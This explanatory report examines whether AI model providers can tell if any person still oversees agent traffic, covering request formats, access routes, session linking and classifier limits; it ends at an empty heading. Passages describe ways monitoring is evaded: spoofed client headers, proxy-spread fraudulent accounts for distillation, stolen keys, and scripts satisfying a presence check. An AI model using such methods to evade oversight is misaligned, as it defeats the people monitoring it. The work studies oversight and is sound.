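# Whether model API providers can tell if any human remains behind agent traffic

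## What a model provider sees and what counts as a human behind an agent

An inference provider is a company that runs AI models and answers requests that customers' software sends over the internet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their own models, and cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) also run models developed by other firms. Customers' software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which sets the format they must follow. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that the provider uses to identify the customer's software and determine whom to bill.

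Some of those requests come from agents. An agent is an AI model that works in a loop and can take actions with tools, such as running code or sending email. Anthropic describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until the task is done or the agent has to check in with a person. The harness is the software around the model that sends the requests, runs the tools and keeps the loop going. The operator is the person or organisation that set up the agent and is responsible for it.

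Model providers see an agent's requests but rarely its operators. An agent can keep sending requests for months after everyone responsible for it has stopped paying attention, and those requests may look just like the ones from a well-maintained automated service. Whether a provider could tell the difference depends on what reaches its servers and on what it means for a human to be "behind" an agent, which is not obvious.

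### The path of one request

Suppose an agent needs today's level of the S&P 500, the example used in *Create a Message*, Anthropic's reference page for requests to its Claude models. The harness first assembles a package of text: a system prompt, which gives the model its standing instructions, then the conversation so far, then a definition of each tool the model may use. The only tool here is get_stock_price, with a description and the form its input must take.

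The model returns a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run get_stock_price for the ticker ^GSPC. The harness does the lookup on the customer's side and sends a second request containing the result, "259.75 USD" in the example. The model can answer the question only after it receives this result.

That second request repeats everything in the first because the Claude API is stateless, meaning that the customer sends the full conversation every time, as Anthropic's *Messages examples* explains. A long task therefore reaches the provider as a series of growing requests, and an analyst can often read the whole history of a job in the latest one. However, the harness supplies that history, and it can include earlier turns in the model's voice that Claude never wrote.

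The stock price also comes back in a message with the role "user". In this format, the "user" is whatever is on the other side of the conversation from the model, which in an agent's work is usually a program reporting what a tool returned. An analyst who counted user messages as human messages would therefore attribute many messages to a person even when a script had been running unattended for months.

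Besides the text of a request, the provider sees metadata such as when the request arrived, how large it was, which API key it used, which network address it came from and, usually, the name and version of the client software. A customer can add an identifier for the person it is acting for. Anthropic makes this field optional and asks customers to use an opaque string, with no name, email address or phone number.

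Model providers don't receive some of the information that would settle whether a human remains behind an agent. No field in Anthropic's API reference records what triggered a request, so a keypress and a timer can produce identical requests. The customer keeps the harness's code, its schedule, and its rules for when to stop and ask someone. If the harness sends its planning to one company's model and its routine work to another's, each company sees only its own share. Providers also can't see what people do with the output.

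For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Anthropic could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same piece of work, and it warned that an agent that looks autonomous at the API may have a human reviewer downstream. It also could not determine whether the financial trades Claude ordered ever took place, and it believed that many apparent data thefts were really security tests. A provider can observe an action directly when the tool runs on the provider's own servers, as with web search. For other tools, it sees only the request for an action and, later, the harness's report of the result.

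### Four kinds of human presence

The phrase "a human behind it" runs together at least four situations.

In the simplest arrangement, a person types an instruction, reads the response and types another. Much of the work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, probably looks like this. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn, measured from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasts about 45 seconds.

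A person may instead let the agent choose the steps and either approve them or watch. As people gain experience with Claude Code, they tend to approve less and watch more. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve every action. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions (a session is one continuous piece of work by one agent), roughly 20% of sessions run with all approvals set to automatic. By 750 sessions, the share is above 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving to monitoring. That seems plausible, though the company concedes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more correction.

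A person can watch an agent without the provider seeing any sign of it, because someone who follows an entire run and never objects adds nothing to the requests. In interactive Claude Code sessions, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Going 45 minutes without human input is therefore unusual in these sessions, but it does happen, and it is poor evidence that the person has left for good.

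Nobody watches an unattended agent, but it has an operator who maintains it and would answer if the provider got in touch. Many of these agents do routine work by design. One group of tool calls in Anthropic's sample consisted of automated health checks run on a heartbeat, a timer that wakes an agent at set intervals without anyone prompting it. Claude scored the group 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. The high autonomy score here reflects only routine automation.

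An abandoned agent still runs, but nobody maintains it or would step in if something broke, and its operator would not reply to a message. It may have the same harness, timer and system prompt as when someone maintained it, so an unattended agent can become abandoned without any change in its traffic.

Providers have the most trouble telling unattended agents from abandoned ones, and that distinction matters most for whether any human remains. When a person prompts an agent, new instructions appear in the conversation, and when a person has to approve its actions, the wait may delay the next request. Maintenance shows up only rarely, perhaps as a new system prompt after months of the old one, and a provider can't tell whether anyone is reachable until somebody tries to contact them. One borderline case is an operator who has forgotten about an agent but would answer an email about it. Nobody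 maintains that agent, but one message could bring a person back, so in practice it is closer to an unattended agent than an abandoned one.

### Operators and end users

An end user is someone who talks to an agent or receives its output without controlling it. When a programmer runs a coding agent on their own project, the operator and the end user are the same person, which is why Claude Code data on human presence can be so clear. With a customer-service agent, the operator and the end user are different parties.

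A shop might put an agent on its website to handle returns, then close without shutting down the site or the agent. Thousands of people might still write to the agent, and the provider would receive recognisably human messages, full of typos, odd questions and complaints, some perhaps about the shop not replying. But none of these people could change the system prompt, correct a wrong refund policy or turn the agent off.

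Human-written text in a request is evidence that a person was involved somewhere, but not necessarily that a person is directing the agent. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when it tried to classify human involvement. Many transcripts include something a person wrote, such as a post the agent is moderating, even though no person is steering the agent.

The identifiers that providers offer their customers do not help much here, because they serve a different purpose. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends, but does not require, that customers send a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user. OpenAI can use it to trace misuse to one individual, so that the whole customer is less likely to lose access because of a single abuser. A thousand different safety identifiers on one account would suggest a thousand end users, but OpenAI could not tell from them whether the account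 has an operator.

### How an agent outlives its operator's attention

Ordinary events can leave an agent running with no human behind it. A developer sets up a scheduled job on a rented server, gives it an API key and moves to another project or another employer. The key may well belong to the company, in which case it can keep working after the developer leaves. The charges go automatically to a card or a corporate account. For instance, customers who use Claude through Microsoft's cloud pay for it on their monthly Azure bill, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, and a small agent's charges are easy to miss on a large firm's cloud bill. If the firm closes, the agent can run until the money runs out or the server stops.

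The operator may not need a server, because Anthropic's Managed Agents service runs the agent loop for the customer and can start it on a schedule. Anthropic's own platform sets no limit on how long a session can run autonomously. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a stricter rule for customers who come through AWS, where a session must reauthenticate after six hours without any user events. Any event with the role "user" satisfies this rule, and a script can presumably send one, so the rule probably doesn't confirm that a person is present.

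Providers care whether a human remains behind an agent partly because they sometimes need someone to reply. When AWS's automated systems flag possible abuse on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, the company may email the address on the account to ask what the customer is doing. Customers who don't respond may lose access, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If the agent has been abandoned, the email goes to a mailbox that no one reads.

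*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety argument. It draws on interviews with 14 practitioners about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control, and concludes that traffic to inference providers is the most reliable structural place to look, since an agent with frontier abilities must send every step of its reasoning through a small number of companies. According to the paper, outsiders will probably see less of agents that run entirely on their operator's own hardware. The paper also reports that as agents prove useful, people review the output less critically, lose track of what the agent has done and hand over decisions they never meant to hand over. If that is right, abandonment need not happen at a specific time, because operators can gradually stop paying attention while they are still employed. The paper describes its frameworks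 as exploratory and does not estimate how many agents have been abandoned this way.

### What each access route reveals

So far this report has treated the provider as a single company with a clear view of its own traffic. But one company may develop a model and another run it, and the same model can be sold through half a dozen channels. The table describes the main channels as of late 2026.

| Route | Who runs the model | What reaches the model's developer |
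|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Full text, plus identifiers from Anthropic's own harness |
| Claude API, direct | Anthropic | Full text of each request |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Full text of each request |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Full text of each request |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No prompts or outputs |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | No prompts or outputs |
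| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Prompts and outputs for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by required sharing |
| OpenRouter, a reseller | Whichever provider gets the request | Text, with a hashed identity at most, if the developer runs the model |

A provider sees the most when traffic comes from its own product. Anthropic both writes the Claude Code harness and runs the model, so it can link requests across sessions and follow a job from start to finish. When one Claude Code agent starts another, the new agent's requests can carry identifiers for both agents. Anthropic notes that these identifiers last only as long as the agent does and do not identify a person or a device. Claude Code also adds a short block to the system prompt with its version number and a fingerprint derived from the conversation, but customers can turn this block off. Large customers may put a gateway, their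 own relay server, between Claude Code and the provider. Anthropic publishes a list of what a gateway must pass along for Claude Code to keep working.

Direct API traffic comes from thousands of customers and every sort of agent, but the provider did not write the agents' harnesses and has to infer what the harnesses do. The provider has the text at least while it is answering a request, but under agreements with some customers it keeps no copy afterwards.

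General statements about what a model developer can see are most likely to be wrong for cloud platforms, because two products with nearly the same name can give the developer very different access. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs Claude itself. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies Anthropic's software into accounts Anthropic cannot enter, so Anthropic sees neither the logs nor customers' prompts and outputs. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the models, and AWS handles login and billing. Customers signing up give Anthropic an owner's email address, the organisation's name and country, and the intended use. An Anthropic analyst could therefore read an agent's traffic and write to the account's owner. For an agent on Bedrock, the analyst could do neither, and only AWS is in a position to ask whether a human remains behind it.

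The Bedrock arrangement has also changed within the year, so older accounts of it are out of date. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 arrived there in June 2026, customers had to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that no earlier model on the service had required this, and AWS's launch post gave the same terms. AWS has since stopped the sharing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps the text inside its own systems for up to 30 days and does any human review itself, and even customers who still have the old setting switched on share nothing with Anthropic.

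Google Cloud sells Claude in two forms, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic. For the most capable models, it logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share that data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. In Microsoft Foundry, who has access to customer data depends on whose model the customer picks. Anthropic operates the Claude service there even when it runs on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft hosts the OpenAI models itself and states that customers' prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI.

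When a customer uses a model through a reseller, the provider receives the text, but the reseller holds the customer's account. OpenRouter, for example, forwards its customers' requests to many providers. The provider gets the prompt, but if it requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends only a hashed one, a scrambled code that cannot easily be turned back into a name. If the customer supplies no identifier for its end users, all of its requests share one identity, whether they come from a single agent or from a thousand people. OpenRouter knows the account but by default keeps only metadata such as token counts and response times, with exceptions for suspected child abuse material and for certain endpoints that require retention. Neither company alone has both the months of text and the contact address that an analyst would want to examine together. An intermediary can also remove the network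 address. DuckDuckGo's *Do any of these providers see my prompts?* explains that the company does this for its chat service, so that prompts seem to come from DuckDuckGo.

An operator can also use more than one route to a model. Anthropic tells customers of its AWS platform that they can run work on several platforms and fail over from one to another. If an agent stops sending requests from one account, an operator who is watching it closely may have moved it elsewhere.

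## Working out which requests belong to one agent

Most of what an analyst would want to measure about an agent requires a series of requests. Gaps and repetition can only be measured across two or more requests, and silence is informative only if earlier requests gave the analyst reason to expect another. If the analyst groups requests that came from different agents, the measurements won't describe any real agent.

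An account that sends one request every half hour may have one agent on a half-hour timer or 48 agents that each run once a day. If the analyst treats 20 equally busy agents as one, traffic falls by only 5% when one of them stops, and a new system prompt for one agent looks like evidence that someone is maintaining all 20. If the analyst instead splits a long-running agent into hundreds of short conversations, each conversation looks new, and the analyst misses that the same agent has been doing the same job for months.

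### Four requests

The four requests in this invented example use the same API key and the same client software.

| Request | Time | System prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Monitor the returns inbox | "Check for new mail" |
| 2 | 09:01 | Monitor the returns inbox | All of request 1, the model's tool call and three emails |
| 3 | 09:30 | Monitor the returns inbox | "Check for new mail" |
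| 4 | 09:31 | Summarise complaints in two sentences | The text of one email |

Requests 1 and 2 clearly belong to the same agent, because request 2 contains request 1. Requests 3 and 4 are ambiguous. Perhaps all four come from one agent, which a heartbeat wakes every half hour, and request 4 is its harness using the model to shorten an email. Or perhaps there are three agents. The customer might run a separate inbox agent for each of two shops, with request 3 coming from the second, and request 4 might come from a summariser that another team built.

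If the requests came from one agent, it sends them at half-hour intervals and is still working. If they came from three, they have no regular timing, and the first shop's agent has sent nothing since 09:01. More traffic would help the analyst tell which is true, particularly if request 3 led to the same emails as request 1, but the analyst would have to look for that connection.

### What Anthropic can link

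In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "no reliable way" to link independent API requests into sessions. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic therefore analysed each tool call separately, along with any accompanying conversation, without reconstructing how actions added up over time. Agents that make many calls in a row, such as coding agents that edit the same files repeatedly, were overrepresented in the sample. The study can describe the mix of agent activity but not the number of agents, which is the denominator needed to calculate what share of agents nobody maintains.

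Claude Code is different because Anthropic writes both the client and the server software. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* lists a header that uniquely identifies the current session. Recent versions can also send a random identifier for the user prompt that a request serves, and any agents started by that prompt send the same identifier. Labels like these make counting sessions straightforward. A separate Anthropic study of Claude Code covered about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people.

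For the rest of its API traffic, Anthropic would have to piece sessions together from whatever the requests happen to contain.

### The available links

The API key is the obvious place to start, since every request has one. Anthropic ties each key to an account and a workspace within it, but not to an agent. A developer can put the same key into thousands of copies of a program, and one agent can change keys when its operator replaces an old one. Some requests may not come from the key's owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI API keys during their break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the owner was still using that key, an analyst who grouped requests by key would have mixed the owner's work with the thieves'.

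The text of the requests is a better way to link them. Because the Claude API normally requires customers to resend the whole conversation with each request, an analyst can check whether a new request begins with the text of an earlier one. Joining these matches gives the chain of requests in one conversation. A coincidental match is very unlikely if the shared text includes a long tool result or a paragraph the model wrote.

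The chain breaks when the harness edits the history. Many harnesses keep long conversations manageable by replacing older turns with a summary, which developers call compaction. The next request then no longer begins like the last one. Other harnesses insert reminders or change the available tools partway through.

Anthropic has recently made such edits harder. Claude returns its reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the harness sends back with later requests. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks on some newer models that the system prompt, tools and messages before a block are the same as when the model produced it. If they differ, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to drop the affected reasoning. The check began with accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 and covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic introduced it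 to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning, but it should also leave more conversations with an unchanged opening that an analyst can match. The February statement may therefore now be somewhat too pessimistic, at least for requests within one conversation.

Even a perfect chain covers only one conversation. An agent on a heartbeat may start a new conversation each time it runs, so today's request may contain nothing from yesterday's conversation. The analyst can try to connect the two runs by their system prompt and tool definitions, but these are identical in every copy made from the same template. Sometimes a detail identifies the agent, such as a shop's name in the instructions or a file that the agent wrote on Monday and read on Tuesday. The analyst can compare the two days only if the provider kept Monday's text, which its agreements with some customers forbid.

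A provider can issue its own identifiers when it stores the conversation for the customer. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a beta feature called message threads, in which the API stores the conversation and the customer sends only new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, so an agent that runs every half hour would need a new one each time. Anthropic's hosted agents have longer-lasting identifiers. According to Anthropic's *Threads*, each hosted agent session has one primary thread and may have child threads that the main agent starts. These identifiers help only with customers who have moved their agents onto Anthropic's service.

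End-user identifiers are meant to group requests by person. OpenAI suggests that customers send a hashed username or email address, or a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. The same field can therefore identify a person in one request and a single visit in another. Claude Code puts a session identifier in Anthropic's equivalent field, according to LLM Gateway, a service that relays requests to model providers. Customers have some reason to supply these identifiers, because the whole organisation is then less likely to lose access over one abuser. Vercel offers the same protection to customers who reach OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta through its relay (*AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*). However, an agent that processes invoices overnight has no end user, so its operator has no obvious value to send.

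Headers from the client software can be more informative, but only if the client sends accurate ones. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running models, recognises the session headers of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source coding agent OpenCode. Developers of other clients have to add a session identifier themselves. NVIDIA's *Session IDs* recommends one identifier for each chain of reasoning and tool use, so a planning agent and the research agent it starts would have different identifiers, linked by another header. A client can also mark the end of a session. If it doesn't, the server has to wait for an idle timeout and infer that the session is over. A short script that calls a model directly may send none of these headers, and a client can easily send false ones.

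Network addresses are harder to fake, but they don't correspond to agents either. Many programs can share the address of a company network or a cloud server, and a proxy service can spread one program across many addresses. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Claude played most of the people whom users could meet, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The studio had spread its access across many throwaway organisations, but it sent its API traffic through a proxy for which Anthropic lists a single address. An analyst would have counted many customers by account, thousands of agents by persona and one operation by address.

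In that case, the address was probably the best guide to whether a human remained, because one studio controlled everything behind it. The analyst needs to group requests by operator, so some grouping errors are less serious than others. Merging a hundred copies of one template on a single key does little harm if the same people maintain all the copies or nobody maintains any. Merging agents that belong to different teams is much worse, because one team's updates can hide that another team has disbanded.

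### The distillation campaigns

Five days after Anthropic published its statement about sessions, it announced that it had traced about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the accounts had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The two announcements are compatible because linking accounts to organisations is a different task from linking requests to agents, and in some ways an easier one.

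The three companies reached Claude through proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. DeepSeek's accounts could be linked because they shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing, apparently to spread the load. Anthropic then used request metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek, and it matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff there. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the lab's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

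A single account would have revealed little of this. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data. Thousands of legitimate customers might write something similar, but the prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

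By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, in what it called the largest distillation attack it had measured. It attributed over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and smaller totals over shorter periods to DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi. Alibaba had used nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections, which weakened the links that had exposed DeepSeek. When Anthropic banned these accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts, because banning them one at a time achieves less.

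Identifying the organisation that controlled the accounts still left the origin of much of the traffic unexplained. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also passed on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Over ten days, Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Anthropic could identify Moonshot, but the people and agents who wrote the requests were Moonshot's customers. An analyst who treated each account as one agent could have attributed several strangers' requests to the same agent.

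### Outside harnesses on Claude subscriptions

Anthropic's other large effort began with the simpler question of whether requests that appeared to come from Claude Code really did. A Claude subscription costs a flat monthly fee, but an agent running overnight can use far more computing than a person typing. Some developers connected their subscriptions to outside harnesses. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that OpenCode did this by sending headers that made its requests look like the official client's.

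Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness." His main reason was that outside harnesses caused bugs and unusual patterns of use that Anthropic could not properly diagnose, and users blamed the model when something went wrong. Claude Code sends Anthropic telemetry, which is data about how the software is running. Imitations presumably omit most of this data, which could help Anthropic detect them, although the company has not explained how its safeguards work. Anthropic's abuse filters also automatically banned some accounts in error, and the company had to restore them.

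The policy then changed twice in the spring. In an email that one recipient posted on Hacker News as *Tell HN*, Anthropic told subscribers that from 4 April subscription limits would no longer cover third-party harnesses. It would start with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent tool, which subscribers could keep using if they paid for the extra usage. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users could end up paying as much as 50 times what they had before. In May, Anthropic brought outside tools back to its paid plans with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Its current terms still forbid outside developers to route requests through their users' subscription logins, and it bases its advertised usage limits on "ordinary, individual usage".

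During the same months, Anthropic was testing a less visible way to link traffic. Ars Technica (2026) reported in July that Claude Code contained hidden markers that flagged a user's time zone, use of a proxy and possible connection to Chinese AI labs. Shihipar confirmed that Anthropic had added them in March as an experiment to catch unauthorised resellers and distillation. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) objected that developers expect some telemetry from a coding tool, but not a hidden channel. A provider that writes the client can add almost any label, but doing so reduces its customers' privacy and trust to some extent.

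Checks on client identity have limited value for finding abandoned agents. They can separate official software from imitations, but they don't show which requests come from the same agent. A genuine copy of Claude Code that someone left running on a schedule and forgot about would also pass every check.

### A lone agent

Anthropic had a strong reason to investigate in both cases, since competitors were copying its models and flat-rate customers were using more computing than they paid for. It also had many accounts to compare. A payment card is revealing mainly when hundreds of accounts use it, and synchronised timing can only be seen across two or more accounts.

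An abandoned agent will often have one account, a valid card and a modest bill. No other accounts work with it, and there is no reason for its client software to send false headers. Nothing about it would prompt an investigation, and an investigator using the methods that exposed the distillation campaigns would have no related accounts to compare.

If the account has only one agent, every request on the key belongs to that agent, so the analyst may not need those methods. Weeks of traffic with the same system prompt and tools, and never two conversations in progress at once, would suggest that there is only one agent. Requests on a shared company key are much harder to separate, because the agent of an employee who left last year may still be running alongside a dozen others that current staff update every week.

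## Judging human involvement from what a request contains

Once the analyst has grouped the requests that belong to one agent, or has settled for a single request, they read the text. A person who steers an agent usually writes some of it. But scripts, other models and people with no control over the agent also add text, and a person who only watches the agent may add none.

### Who writes the "user" messages

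In agent traffic, a "user" message is most often a tool result, but it can also be a template that a script sends every morning, an email that the harness forwards, or another agent's output. When one agent delegates part of its job to a second, its instruction becomes the user message in the second agent's conversation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that the task then looks as if a user had fully authorised it.

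Researchers who study coding agents often use "turn" to mean everything the agent does between one human input and the next. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* applies a definition of this kind to telemetry from Claude Code. Ordinary API traffic has no label for messages that a person typed, so an analyst would have to work out from the text where each turn begins.

In the first of two invented transcripts, a developer at a clinic uses a coding agent to fix the booking page. The conversation has six user messages. The first reads "date picker is a day off for patients in Auckland, see booking.js". The next three are tool results: the contents of a file, the output of a command and a failed test. The model then proposes changing the server's time zone, and the developer replies in the fifth message, "no, leave the server on UTC, fix it in the browser". The last is another test result.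 The developer wrote two of the six messages, 23 words in all.

The second transcript comes from an agent that answers a hotel's email. It opens with "New message in the reservations inbox. Draft a reply following the house rules." One tool result contains a guest's email that reads "Hi, me again!! I said the 14th, NOT the 15th. can someone please fix this", and another contains the booking. After the model drafts a reply, a user message reads "Too formal, and you have not mentioned the refund. Please revise." The last message confirms that the harness sent the email. A script wrote the opening message, a second agent that checks drafts wrote the request for revisions, and nobody at the hotel has read any of the exchange.

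The hotel guest is a real person and clearly annoyed, but can get one booking changed at most, whereas the developer's second message redirected the whole job. An analyst who looked for typos, impatience and corrections would still probably pick the hotel's transcript as the one with a person in charge.

The comment about tone is harder to attribute, because it also responds to the agent's latest work and changes what the agent does next. One transcript may not be enough to tell whether a hotel manager or a model wrote it. With several hundred transcripts, the analyst might notice that a comment of about the same length follows every draft, at any hour, and never mentions anything outside the draft. If the checking agent uses the same API key, its instructions will also appear in other requests made with that key.

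### A million tool calls

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude estimate whether a human was involved in each of the nearly one million tool calls in its sample. Claude read each call with the system prompt and the preceding conversation, and also estimated how complex the task was.

Claude judged that 73% of the calls had a human in the loop in some way, and that 80% had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

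Anthropic checked some of Claude's classifications by hand. The "no human" classifications were nearly always right, but the "human" ones were sometimes wrong, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. For illustration, if one in ten "human" classifications were wrong, the 73% would fall to about 66%, and if one in five were wrong, it would fall to about 58%.

The "no human" verdict is the more reliable one, which helps an analyst looking for abandoned agents. But searching only among those verdicts would probably miss an important group, the abandoned agents that still deal with the public. A closed shop's agent, for example, may still get messages from customers, and a classifier that treats human text as a sign of human control will tend to report a human there.

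The 27% of calls outside the "human" group may include some that Claude could not judge, as well as confirmed cases of a machine working alone. Anthropic gave Claude an opt-out answer, such as "not inferable", for each thing it had to classify.

The 80% figure is even weaker evidence of whether anyone is present. An agent's read-only database account is a safeguard, and it works just as well five years after the person who set it up has left. Anthropic expects the share of calls with direct human oversight to be no higher than 80%, and it could be much lower.

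For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the customer data behind the classifications, so they validated Claude's answers against internal data where possible. Claude and a person checking by hand both have only the transcript, so neither would know if someone reviewed the results later. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the human involvement that the text supports, but the share of calls whose results someone eventually looks at could be higher.

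Anthropic offers two explanations for the gap between simple and complex tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Both seem reasonable, though Anthropic could not measure users' experience on the API. Compaction on long jobs might also widen the gap, because it can replace the instructions a person typed with a model's summary, which looks less human.

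### How the question affects the answer

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) illustrates how fragile these classifications can be. In spring 2026, three outside groups each studied about 250,000 conversations through Anthropic Insights, a tool in which Claude answers a researcher's questions about every conversation and the researcher sees only the totals. Anthropic found that the answers were sensitive to how the questions were worded. Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups had first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic.

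A model will usually answer a question even if it has no basis for an answer. The *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical question about each user's attitude to running. Claude might conclude that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading suggests a taste for sitting still. Anthropic advises including an explicit "n/a" option or filtering the conversations first. It also warns against citing the tool's published accuracy figures to support judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, because the original tests covered only conversation topics. The figures presumably don't support judgements about who controls an agent either.

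The Stanford University group has published the question about human control that it put to Claude in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026). Claude had to choose one of five levels, from the AI handling the task alone to continuous human involvement, or answer that the level could not be assessed. The question is about how much control the human had in the conversation, but the level definitions mostly describe what the AI needs. The second level, for instance, is "AI agent needs minimal human input for optimal performance." Need and control can differ, because a careful supervisor could give a lot of input to an agent that needs almost none, or an agent that badly needs a person could be left without one.

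The question is also hard to apply to the hotel's transcript because it does not specify whose involvement counts. The guest provides plenty of input, but the hotel's staff provide none. This ambiguity matters less on Claude.ai, where the person typing is normally also the person in charge. The group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations there. The similarity to the API study's 73% is a coincidence, because the Claude.ai figure measures who leads a chat and the API figure measures whether a tool call has any human in the loop.

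An analyst could avoid some of this by asking narrower questions, such as who wrote the most recent instruction, whether its author could have written it before this run began, and whether anyone who appears in the text has the power to change the agent's purpose. Each question needs a "cannot tell" option, which Claude would probably choose often, leaving the analyst with fewer verdicts but also fewer guesses.

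### Approvals and refusals

People often supervise agents by approving certain actions, usually in the customer's own software. The model returns a tool call, and the application shows it to a reviewer and runs the tool once the reviewer approves. The provider then receives a tool result with the same text it would have contained without a reviewer.

Even a company that hosts the agent may not know whether a person approved an action. On Bedrock Agents, an AWS setting can pause the agent before a chosen function and send the function's name and inputs to the customer's application, which can ask a user for a yes or no. In a second arrangement, the application receives the function call and decides how to handle it, perhaps by showing it to a person or running an automatic check. AWS can see that the agent is waiting for a reply, but a reply from a validation script may look the same as one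 from a person.

A refusal usually leaves more evidence in a request than an approval does, because the model has to be told that it cannot go ahead. But refusals are rare: according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. If each decision were independent, a person who refused 3% of prompts would have about a 54% chance of approving 20 in a row and a 22% chance of approving 50. Real decisions are not independent, and someone who approves everything by reflex could go for months without refusing.

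Users review plans more closely, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. If we again assume each decision is independent, a person would accept three plans in a row only about 23% of the time, so an analyst could learn roughly as much from three plans as from 50 permission prompts.

Answers to the agent's own questions may be better evidence still. In the February study, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, Claude asked the user to choose between approaches, and in 12% it needed a missing password or other access. A reply that picks an approach and gives a reason specific to the project would be hard to write in advance. But a harness can automatically answer with something like "use your best judgement",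 so the analyst would need to check what the reply says.

Many agents involve a person only at their riskiest steps. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of agent loops, specifications for how an agent should keep working without step-by-step prompts. Of these, 36% included human approval, mostly where an action was destructive, involved money or affected live or outside systems. According to the paper, this is sensible because people trust plausible plans too readily and their attention is most valuable where a mistake cannot be undone.

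The 36% is compatible with Anthropic's 73%, because the first is a share of designs, the second is a share of calls, and a person can be in the loop without approving anything. But where these approvals occur affects what a random sample will contain. If an operator reviews only irreversible actions, and these make up 0.8% of the agent's calls as they did in Anthropic's sample, more than 99% of the calls will come from steps that nobody was meant to review.

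*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An "operator" here is a user who directs the work closely, whether or not that person set the agent up. Requests probably contain less evidence of the user at each successive level. A collaborator writes a lot and a consultant answers questions, while an approver may leave only the occasional refusal. An observer leaves no evidence unless something goes wrong.

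### Attended work that looks unattended

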